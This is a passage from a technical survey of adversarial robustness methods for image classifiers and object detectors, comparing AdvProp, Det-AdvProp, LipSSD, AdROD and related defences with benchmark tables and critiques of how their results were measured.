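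Their COCO comparison appears to have a similar problem, listing AP50 figures for the older methods in a column for the stricter COCO AP. On AP50, FROD-DAT beats CWAT by 11.9 points on clean images, much more than the paper claims, and by 1.1 points under the classification attack.

FROD's robustness also needs a finer test, because Awais and colleagues do not give the step size of their PGD attack, and RobustDet showed how much step size can matter. Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN scored 69.7 on clean VOC images and 32.2 under a 20-step attack, better than FROD-DAT on both, though image sizes and other settings may differ. Adversarial training throughout the detection stage seems to be worth the extra computation, at least when the free method keeps it low.

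### A benchmark of attacks and training mixes

Winter and colleagues took a different route in February 2026. They did not use robust backbones, and instead asked which adversarial images make the best training data. They first compared four published attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on VOC images:

- OSFD distorts the features that a detector relies on, with no particular error in mind.
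- EBAD makes a detector mislabel objects. It combines several known detectors to build the image and queries a further one to refine it.
- CAA also causes wrong labels, and exploits the fact that certain objects usually appear together.
- PhantomSponges applies one fixed change to every image to make detectors report objects that do not exist.

Besides AP50, they used two metrics that separate localisation from classification. AP_loc treats all classes as one, so it ignores wrong labels. The classification success ratio is the share of true objects for which the most confident well-placed box has the right label. EBAD lowered the classification success ratio of YOLOv3 by 51.0 per cent but AP_loc by only 19.5 per cent.

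They also used LPIPS to measure how visible the attacks were. LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's features, and it matches human judgement better than pixel differences do. OSFD changed no pixel by more than 7, but its LPIPS score was 0.19, well above the 0.11 for EBAD at a budget of 10, so two attacks with similar budgets can look quite different to a person.

OSFD was the strongest attack overall. Its images computed against YOLOv3 lowered AP50 by more than 84 per cent on six of the seven detectors and by 27.3 per cent on the seventh, DINO, a recent transformer-based detector. DINO's AP50 fell more, by 40.2 per cent, on images computed against a Mask R-CNN with a backbone from the same family, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding about shared backbones.

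As a defence, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked VOC images. In the mixed sets, each photograph appeared in only one version. The table gives AP50 for each training set, with the attack's strength setting in brackets.

| Training images | Clean images | CAA (30) | EBAD (50) | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 |
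| EBAD (10) | 75.4 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| EBAD (50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| CAA (30) | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA (30) | 72.2 | 67.6 | 59.5 | 67.2 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA (30) | 73.1 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| 33% OSFD, 33% CAA (30), 34% clean | 71.7 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD (50) | 70.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD (50) | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
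| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims worked best. A detector trained only on OSFD images scored 53.5 against EBAD. Replacing a quarter of those images with EBAD images raised the score to 64.8 and lowered the clean score by only 0.5 points. Mixing OSFD with CAA helped less.

Including clean images in the training set did not consistently recover clean accuracy. The mix with 34 per cent clean images scored 71.7 on clean images, half a point below the equal mix of OSFD and CAA. With CAA as the only attack, reducing its share of the training images from 100 to 25 per cent recovered about 2 points of clean AP50 but lowered AP50 under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. Winter and colleagues therefore recommend training only on attacked images.

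The best mix loses just 2.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 10.7 for Li and colleagues, but the two figures are for different kinds of robustness. Winter and colleagues do not say that they computed new attacks against each defended detector, and the scores suggest that they reused images made to attack the original detectors. The detector trained on EBAD (50) scored higher on images from the weaker EBAD (10) attack (70.0) than on clean images (68.7), which would be very surprising if the attack had targeted that detector. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised AP50 under EBAD (10) from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the better match between training and test images, but it also shows that changing a detector's weights can easily weaken an attack made for the old ones.

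These detectors have therefore learned to handle known attack images, but an attacker with access to the new weights could probably still find others that fool them. Running 20-step PGD on the finished YOLOv3 models would show how much robustness the 2.8 points correspond to.

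## Separating the two kinds of image only during training

RobustDet chose its kernels separately for each image, and an attacker could influence the choice. A safer design would treat clean and adversarial images differently during training but send every image through the same fixed network at inference, so that an attacker has no discriminator to fool. Such methods already existed for classifiers when RobustDet appeared, and its failure is a good reason to return to them. They still need testing under attack, because a fixed network can be just as fragile as one with badly chosen kernels.

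Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced AdvProp, one of the earliest of these designs, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They aimed to improve accuracy on clean images rather than defend against attacks. They trained classifiers on clean and adversarial images but gave each kind its own batch normalization layers.

### Why one set of statistics fits neither kind

A batch normalization layer takes each channel of a feature map, subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a scale $s$ and a shift $t$ that the network learns:

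$$\hat h = s\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + t.$$

Real layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both and uses them at test time, so that the result for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 1 and variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. After normalization, the clean values centre on −0.71 and the adversarial values on 0.71, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. The mixed statistics match neither kind of image, and at test time the layer would apply them to mostly clean images.

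Xie and colleagues proposed that this mismatch is a main reason why training on both kinds of image had lowered clean accuracy in earlier work. Their first evidence was indirect and came from training EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized classifier, on ImageNet. It scored 81.7 per cent on clean images after normal training, 78.2 per cent after training only on adversarial images, and 81.5 per cent after training on adversarial images and then on clean ones. The clean training therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but they did not check how much robustness remained afterwards.

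### AdvProp

AdvProp adds an auxiliary set of batch normalization layers for adversarial images. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Attack the clean images, computing the gradients through the auxiliary layers.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main layers and compute the loss.
3. Run the adversarial images through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss.
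4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Both kinds of image share the convolutions and all other layers. For EfficientNet-B7, a larger classifier in the same family, the auxiliary layers increase the number of parameters by 0.5 per cent. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers and uses only the main ones.

The table shows clean accuracy (%) on ImageNet for ResNets of increasing depth. The training attack had a budget of 4 and took five steps of size 1.

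| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Adversarial, one set of layers | 73.5 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| AdvProp | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

With separate layers, training on adversarial images slightly raised accuracy instead of lowering it. The separation mattered less for large EfficientNets. EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.5 per cent with normal training, 85.1 with adversarial images and one set of layers, and 85.2 with AdvProp's separate layers. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks handle mixed images better, and that their perturbation budget of 4 kept clean and adversarial images more similar than the budget of 16 in earlier work.

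With a five-step attack, AdvProp needs seven forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one in normal training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which looks for versions that need less compute, reports that shortening the original method's training to 15 epochs severely reduced its accuracy, to 66.8 per cent.

### The attacker faces the clean layers

Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, and the design gives little reason to expect much robustness. Every adversarial training image passes through the auxiliary layers, so the loss never penalises mistakes the network makes on adversarial images when it uses its main layers. The network uses those main layers at test time, and a white-box attacker computes gradients through them. Some robustness may carry over through the convolutions, but otherwise AdvProp resembles a RobustDet whose discriminator classifies every image as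 clean.

A developer could keep the auxiliary layers instead, but the network would then be less accurate on clean images. Xie and colleagues ran clean images through the auxiliary layers to measure how much the two kinds of image differ. EfficientNet-B3 scored 81.8 per cent with its main layers and 78.6 with its auxiliary ones, only 0.4 points better than a network trained on adversarial images alone. The gap between main and auxiliary layers was 3.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 for B7. So AdvProp seems to let the developer choose between a clean and an adversarial version of the network after training, more than it combines the strengths of both.

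### Det-AdvProp

In 2021 Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CWAT) applied the idea to EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, testing six sizes from the small D0 to the large D5. They first took backbones that others had already trained with AdvProp and fine-tuned them normally for detection. The advantage disappeared, and the resulting detectors did about as well as those with ordinary backbones, and sometimes worse, on both clean and distorted images.

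Det-AdvProp uses adversarial images in the detection training itself. For each image, it makes one attack on the class loss and one on the box loss, both computed through the auxiliary layers, and chooses between them by MTD's rule. Unlike MTD, it also trains on the clean image, which goes through the main layers, and its perturbation budget is usually 1, compared with 8 for MTD.

The scores below are COCO AP. The distorted images are COCO photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. For the VOC columns, Chen and colleagues ran the COCO detectors on VOC photographs without further training.

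| Detector | Clean COCO, normal | Clean COCO, Det-AdvProp | Distorted, normal | Distorted, Det-AdvProp | VOC, normal | VOC, Det-AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 67.4 | 68.2 |

The paper's headline gains are larger, at 1.1 points on clean images, 3.8 on distorted images and 1.3 on VOC, but they come from combining Det-AdvProp with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image transformations. Det-AdvProp alone gains at most 0.8, 2.7 and 0.8 points, respectively. Its clean gains are probably slightly overstated, because Chen and colleagues tried two types of training attack on each detector and reported whichever gave the better clean score. With the stronger type, D0, D1 and D2 scored 0.1 to 0.3 points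 lower than with normal training.

Without a pre-trained backbone, the gains were larger, at 0.5 to 2.1 points, but the detectors started from lower scores. D3 rose from 41.7 to 43.8, still well below the 46.8 it reached with normal training and a pre-trained backbone.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues test the finished detectors on noise and blur, not on adversarial images computed against them, so the improvements there are not evidence of adversarial robustness. They also claim, from a comparison in an appendix, that Det-AdvProp largely outperforms MTD in both clean accuracy and robustness. Det-AdvProp would solve the loss of clean accuracy only if it did so under PGD with small steps and a budget of 8, with gradients through the main layers. Its small training budget makes that unlikely.

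### Blocking one gradient

With separate normalization, the convolutions can still receive conflicting updates from clean and adversarial images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) tested the effect of removing this conflict directly when training a classifier.

Invariance regularization penalises any difference between a network's features for a clean image, $z$, and for its adversarial version, $z'$. (The second term of TRADES does the same with predictions.) In a simple form the penalty is $|z'-z|^2$. If $J$ and $J'$ are the derivatives of $z$ and $z'$ with respect to the weights, its gradient is

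$$2\,J'^{\top}(z'-z) \;-\; 2\,J^{\top}(z'-z).$$

A step against the first term moves the adversarial features towards the clean ones, as intended, but a step against the second moves the clean features towards the adversarial ones, which may damage features that already worked. A stop-gradient operation removes the second term by treating $z$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

The stop-gradient removed the measured conflict, but alone it improved the balance between accuracy and robustness in only two cases, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Separate batch normalization improved the balance consistently, and the stop-gradient helped when combined with it. The paper's explanation for the stop-gradient's limited benefit alone is that removing half of the penalty lets clean and adversarial features drift further apart, so shared normalization statistics fit them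 even worse.

This is close to the experiment needed to test Dong and colleagues' account of the clean cost, because it reduces the gradient conflict without redesigning the network. The result counts against the idea that removing the conflict is enough, but it isn't decisive because the stop-gradient also weakened the penalty. Mixed batch-normalization statistics can't fully explain the clean cost in detectors either, because Dong and colleagues built their SSDs without batch normalization and MTD still lost a great deal of clean accuracy.

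### Merging two sets of weights

*Generalist* (2023) goes further and trains two classifiers, one for clean accuracy and one for robustness, then combines their parameters into a single global network, the only one needed at test time. The paper reports a better trade-off than joint training and attributes it to being able to train each classifier with its own strategy.

Merging is not obviously different from training on both kinds of image at once. Suppose both networks start from weights $\theta$ and each takes one gradient step of size $\eta$. Their average is

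$$\tfrac12(\theta - \eta g_c) + \tfrac12(\theta - \eta g_a) = \theta - \tfrac{\eta}{2}(g_c + g_a),$$

which is exactly one joint step of half the size, conflict included. A difference can arise only when the networks train separately for several steps, or with different optimizers or learning rates.

The networks cannot drift apart indefinitely, though, because averaging two good networks that have found different solutions can produce a bad one. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged if the weights are (2, 0.5) or (0.5, 2). With the average of those weights, (1.25, 1.25), it returns about 1.56 times the input.

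Merging does have one advantage over AdvProp as a defence, because adversarial images have influenced every weight in the model under attack, including those of the normalization layers. AdvProp trains its main normalization layers only on clean images.

### Three classifier methods from 2026

Other recent methods separate the images by, for example, varying the strength of the training attack or limiting which weights the adversarial images can update. The table compares three of them with plain adversarial training of the same network on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent.

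| Method | Network | Attack | Plain adversarial training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Alignment | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| Multi-budget training, fixed setting | ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 84.07 / 43.10 | 87.44 / 45.16 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | ViT-B | AutoAttack | 85.04 / 41.16 | 82.55 / 41.61 |

**Robust Alignment.** Wang and colleagues had found that they could weaken the attack on training images near the decision boundary with almost no loss of robustness. Their full method adds a consistency term. The trainer makes two altered copies of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$ (by cropping, for instance), attacks each to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, and blends the results. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the term is

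$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big),\; \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2)\Big).$$

The prediction for the blended adversarial image should match the same blend of the two clean predictions. The method gains about one point on each measure over plain adversarial training. It gains 0.27 and 0.22 points over the best earlier consistency method in the same experiments, which scored 83.42 and 47.72. These smaller gains are about the size of the variation between runs.

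**Multi-budget training.** Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train one classifier on budgets from 0 to 8 and give it the budget as an extra input. A small network turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel:

$$h \;\mapsto\; \big(1+s(\epsilon)\big)\,h + t(\epsilon).$$

This is much like AdvProp's second set of normalization layers, except that the setting can vary continuously. When Hou and Liu set this input to the true budget of each test, the classifier scored 93.85 per cent on clean images and 45.16 at a budget of 8. A normally trained network scored 95.09 on clean images, so the loss looks tiny. But no single setting gives both figures:

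| Setting | Clean | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |
| Fixed at 8 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| Plain adversarial training at 8 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Normal training | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The attacker's budget is unknown at test time. Hou and Liu suggest inferring it, possibly by detecting adversarial images, but leave this to future work. Doing so would bring back a discriminator and the weakness that broke RobustDet.

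With the setting fixed at 8, the classifier has one path and still beats plain adversarial training in every column. But that baseline may be weak. Wang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 scored 50.34 per cent under a 100-step attack at the same budget, higher than either of Hou and Liu's networks scored under 20 steps, although the ResNet-18's clean accuracy was lower, at 82.92 per cent. The method also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. A large network trained with it scored 21.82 per cent at a budget of 8, even with the matching setting, compared with 39.61 per cent for plain adversarial training.

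The row for a setting of 0 is the closest result here to a measurement of AdvProp's main layers under attack. With that setting, the classifier trained only on clean images, yet it resists small changes far better than a normal network, so robustness passes through the shared weights. Little of that robustness remains at a budget of 8. Less may carry over in AdvProp, because its two sets of layers are entirely separate, while nearby budget settings influence each other.

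**Sparse fine-tuning.** Wang and colleagues (a third group, unrelated to *Robust Alignment*) started from a pre-trained transformer classifier and let adversarial training change only the weights with the largest adversarial gradients. They choose these weights once, in a calibration epoch, and record them in a mask $m$ of ones and zeros. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

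where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For ViT-B, the mask leaves 3.1 million of 85.2 million weights free to change.

Sparse adversarial training left 96 per cent of the pre-trained classifier's weights unchanged, but it reduced clean accuracy more than full adversarial training did. The classifier originally scored 96.26 per cent on clean images. Full training lowered this by 11.2 points and sparse training by 13.7. Training more weights raised clean accuracy, from 81.51 per cent with the smallest mask to 82.66 per cent with the largest. Apparently, changing the weights needed for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and updating other weights helps to restore it. With the TRADES loss, sparse training scored slightly higher than full training on clean images, at 87.00 against 86.24 per cent, but slightly lower under AutoAttack.

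### Anchoring adversarial images to a frozen model

A method for place recognition uses the idea behind the stop-gradient more thoroughly. A place-recognition system locates a camera by converting its image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and finding the closest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two such systems, SuperVLAD and BoQ. At an attack budget of 1, the closest match was correct for at most 0.2 per cent of images.

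Their defence, ARAFT, fine-tunes the released model $f_0$ into a new model $f_\theta$ with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{rank}} + |f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)|^2.$$

The first term is the model's original training loss on clean images. The second penalizes the model when the attacked image $x'$ is not closer to a correct match than to photographs of other places. The third is the anchor, which pulls the descriptor of the attacked image towards the one that the original model $f_0$ gave the clean image. Since $f_0$ is frozen, this target cannot move towards the adversarial features. Training also starts with one epoch of clean images, and the attack budget rises gradually over the next five epochs.

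Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 5 points of clean accuracy on their validation images. Within that limit, ARAFT raised accuracy under attack, averaged over attack budgets of 2 and 4, from zero to 47.3 per cent for SuperVLAD and 55.3 per cent for BoQ. Clean accuracy fell by 4.6 and 4.7 points respectively. Plain adversarial training had no usable result within the limit, and exceeded ARAFT's accuracy under attack only when clean accuracy fell by 14.3 points for SuperVLAD and 13.0 for BoQ.

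The losses were much larger on new data. The table gives SuperVLAD's average over four test sets, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training, most robust version | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

ARAFT loses 12.3 points of clean accuracy here, and 13.6 for BoQ. SuperVLAD lost only 1.6 points on a test set of street photographs from Pittsburgh, but 17 and 21 on two sets with strong changes of season and lighting. Fine-tuning itself causes some of this loss, since a version trained without attacks lost 6.5 points on one of those two sets. At a budget of 2, ARAFT matches the robustness of plain adversarial training and has ten more points of clean accuracy. At a budget of 4, its higher clean accuracy comes with 9 points less robustness.

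The anchor accounts for much of the clean accuracy. Without it, the most robust version lost 11.1 points on the validation images and scored 50.8 under attack. The robustness also looks sounder than RobustDet's did. Raising the attack from 100 to 500 steps, or restarting it three times, made no difference on the one test set Kira and colleagues tried. Accuracy also fell to zero at an attack budget of about 32, as it should. They did not try gradient-free attacks.

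### From classifiers to detectors

Several of these methods assume that an image has one label or one descriptor. Robust Alignment weakens the attack on an image that lies near the decision boundary, but a street photograph may contain both a distant pedestrian whom the detector barely finds and a bus that it detects easily. Training would have to weaken the attack around the pedestrian but not around the bus. The box loss adds a further difficulty. Chen and colleagues tried giving each of the two attacks its own set of normalization layers, for three sets in all, and the gain in clean accuracy vanished. D3 scored 46.7, against 47.6 with two sets and 46.8 with normal training. They suspect that the two auxiliary sets constrained the training too strongly.

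Detection images are large, so batches are often small, and splitting them makes the statistics noisier. If memory holds eight images and half are adversarial, each set of layers estimates its means from only four, which makes the random error about 1.4 times as large. Running the two kinds of image one after the other avoids this but takes longer.

Many detectors keep their ImageNet statistics frozen, and two sets of layers with identical frozen statistics would do very little to separate clean and adversarial images. A developer could instead unfreeze the statistics, as FROD does, start both sets from the ImageNet values and let them diverge.

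What works also depends on whether the pre-trained backbone is already robust. Li and colleagues froze a robust backbone and still got a fairly robust detector. Kira and colleagues started with a non-robust backbone, and in short trials, freezing four or more of its blocks left accuracy under attack at 0.15 per cent or less, compared with 35.4 per cent when none were frozen. Anchoring a detector's features to an ordinary backbone would therefore require training the whole network. With a robust backbone, it might be enough to add separate normalization layers to Li and colleagues' recipe and then attack the detector with PGD, using small steps, once through each set of layers.

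## Lipschitz limits, generated weights and distillation

Some recent methods try to make a detector robust while losing less accuracy on clean images, without treating clean and adversarial images separately. *LipSSD* limits how strongly the layers of an SSD can amplify a change in the image. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates new detector weights at random for each video frame. *KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of a detector on clean and attacked images to match the original's outputs on the clean ones.

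LipSSD defends against small changes to the whole image, as RobustDet was meant to. AdROD and KDAT defend against patches, which can change a small area of the image by any amount. This difference probably explains much of why AdROD and KDAT lose little clean accuracy.

### Limiting how far an output can move

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the most by which it can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest number $L$ for which every image $x$ and every change $\delta$ satisfy

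$$|g(x+\delta) - g(x)|_2 \le L\,|\delta|_2,$$

where $g$ is the network. The subscript 2 means that the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The attack budget in these experiments therefore limits the total change to an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and not the change to each pixel.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. If three layers have constants of 2, 3 and 1.5, their product is 9, and an input change of size 0.5 can move the output by at most 4.5. If every layer has a constant of 1, the same input change can move the output by at most 0.5.

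Suppose the score for "car" leads the score for "background" by 2. The lead shrinks fastest when the two scores move equally in opposite directions, so an output change of size $c$ can reduce it by at most $\sqrt2\,c$. With a Lipschitz constant of 9, the lead could shrink by up to 6.4, which could change the label, while a constant of 1 limits the reduction to 0.7, so "car" keeps the higher score.

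For a convolution, the constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by this value would bring the constant down to 1, but the layer might then shrink most other inputs, and the training gradients would fade over many layers. LipSSD uses nearly orthogonal layers instead, which keep all the singular values close to 1. During training, each forward pass reshapes the kernel into a matrix $M$, scales it, and repeats the update

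$$M \leftarrow \tfrac32 M - \tfrac12 M M^{\top} M.$$

Each singular value $s$ becomes $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that only sorts values within small groups.

A single hyperparameter, the temperature $\tau$, sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. It enters the class loss as

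$$L_{\text{cls}} = \frac1\tau\,\text{CE}\big(\tau f(x), y\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $f(x)$ are the class scores. With two classes and a lead of 2, a temperature of 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.88, so training can still lower the loss by widening the lead. At a temperature of 5 the probability is already 0.99995, and training concentrates on objects that the detector still gets wrong. A high temperature thus favours clean accuracy, while a low one favours wide leads that are harder for an attacker to overturn.

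### LipSSD's results on three datasets

On VOC, *LipSSD* also reports SLipSSD, a version that rescales the output of each convolution and so allows a larger Lipschitz constant. The table gives AP50. The last three attacks aim to create false objects (fabrication), hide real ones (vanishing) or change their labels (mislabelling).

| Detector | Budget | Clean | Classification | Localization | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
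|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, standard | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Without adversarial training, LipSSD loses 22.1 points on clean images and SLipSSD loses 13.6. On VOC, the SSD trained with MTD has a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than LipSSD. It scores 7.5 points higher on clean images and about the same under the classification and localization attacks, even though it was tested with a larger attack budget.

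The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks comes from adding MTD to SLipSSD and applies only to the mislabelling attack. On the other three unseen attacks, the combination scores 1.6 to 5.2 points higher than an ordinary SSD with MTD. It scores 3.6 and 1.4 points lower on the two attacks used in MTD training, and 2.9 points lower on clean images.

Part of the loss of clean accuracy may come from the starting weights, because the orthogonal layers can't reuse those of an ordinary ImageNet backbone. The paper suggests that pre-training a constrained backbone on ImageNet could help, and Li and colleagues' results with robust backbones make this plausible.

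The loss of clean accuracy nearly disappeared on two specialised datasets. KITTI contains street scenes with three classes (cars, cyclists and pedestrians), and LARD contains simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft. The AP50 figures below are for a budget of 1.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Classification | Localization | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, standard SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
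| KITTI, SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, standard SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD, LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

On KITTI, SLipSSD gains 30.9 points under the classification attack with no loss of clean accuracy. On LARD, it gains 14.6 points but remains easy to attack. The attacked LARD scores come from 1,000 of about 52,000 test images, because attacking such large images takes a lot of computation.

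These attacks are also much weaker per pixel than those on VOC. Spread evenly, a total change of 1 moves each value in a 1024 × 1024 colour image by about 0.14 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a total change of 3 moves each value in a 300 × 300 image by about 1.5. An attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but both averages are far below the usual limit of 8 per pixel.

The paper gives no results for adversarially trained detectors on KITTI or LARD. MTD might also have lost little clean accuracy there, because the datasets have so few classes. A constrained version of FCOS did lose clean accuracy, by 4.0 points on KITTI and 7.7 on LARD.

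### What the limit guarantees

The Lipschitz limit covers only the raw class scores. The layer that produces the final box coordinates is unconstrained, so nothing limits how far a small change in the image can move a box. Even if both outputs were limited, a small change in the scores could push an object below the confidence threshold or change which box non-maximum suppression keeps. *LipSSD* therefore does not claim to be a certified detector, which is one whose detections are proven to survive every attack within a given budget.

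The guarantee on class scores is also weak at the budgets tested. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, an attack of size 3 can shrink one class's lead over another by up to 4.2. One pooling layer in LipSSD has a constant of 3, which triples this figure for all but the first of the six feature maps. SLipSSD's rescaling loosens the limit further. The AP50 scores under attack therefore measure robustness only to the attacks tested, as they do for adversarial training.

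Training the detector takes about twice as long as training a standard SSD, but detection is no slower because the finished layers are ordinary convolutions. The detector also has no discriminator for an attacker to fool. Median smoothing does provide guarantees for both boxes and classes, but each smoothed detection in the published experiments used 2,000 runs of the base detector.

### Weights generated from random noise

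AdROD starts from a normally trained detector and continually changes its weights, so that an attacker cannot prepare a patch for the exact detector in use. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns a random vector into an update for each layer:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

Here $\Theta$ holds the layer's original weights, and $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices that the hypernetwork produces. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, generating all the weights would mean generating 262,144 numbers. In Wu and colleagues' setting, $A$ has four rows and $B$ has four columns, so the hypernetwork generates only 4,096. For a small YOLO detector, this reduced the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

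The random vector also determines how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. Each generated detector learns to process images with a different shuffle, so each receives a different version of the same patch. Training uses only clean images and penalises generated detectors whose weights are too similar.

Both forms of variation were necessary. When the detector combined the results of ten generated detectors, changing only the weights reduced a stop-sign patch's success rate from 72.8 to 61.3 per cent. Adding the shuffling reduced it to 19.5 per cent. However, clean AP50 on COCO fell from 56.2 to 42.4, mainly because keeping every detection from ten detectors produces many false alarms. AdROD has two serving modes that avoid most of this loss:

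- AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame. It keeps their confident detections, plus a few weak ones on which they disagree most, because a patch rarely hides an object from all ten. It then merges these with the original detector's results. Each frame takes 13.1 times as long as with the original detector, or 5.4 frames per second on a small on-board computer.
- AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, at 1.03 times the original cost. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, it runs generated detectors one at a time until it finds the object again. Under attack, it averaged 5.1 times the original cost, or 13.9 frames per second.

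AdROD-I scores 54.1 AP50 on clean COCO images, a loss of 2.1 points. AdROD-II has no comparable score because COCO contains no video, but it should lose almost no clean accuracy while the generated detectors are switched off.

Wu and colleagues report how often a patch makes the detector miss, mislabel or misplace its target, but they do not report AP under attack. AdROD-I reduced the success rate from 68.5 to 17.2 per cent for a rectangular patch on people and from 91.3 to 24.7 per cent for a patch on cars. Adversarial training on stop-sign patches did not help on people, where the patch succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time. On a private road, with a printed patch on a stop sign, the average success rate was 2.5 per cent against AdROD-I and 5.8 per cent against AdROD-II. In a different camera setup, however, a patch succeeded 31.0 and 34.5 per cent of the time.

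### Can an attacker influence the generated weights?

AdROD loses 2.1 points of clean accuracy, which happens to equal RobustDet's loss on VOC, and both detectors change their weights as they run. But RobustDet's weights depend on the image, which the attacker controls, while AdROD generates its weights from random noise that doesn't depend on the image. An attacker can still search for a patch that works against most of the detectors AdROD might generate.

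Wu and colleagues tested such an attack. Their attacker knew the hypernetwork and the noise distribution, but not the random vectors in use. At each step, the attacker generated detectors and adjusted the patch to hide the object from them and from the original detector. The success rate against AdROD-I rose from 19.5 to 25.7 per cent with two generated detectors per step, but fell to 15.3 per cent with ten.

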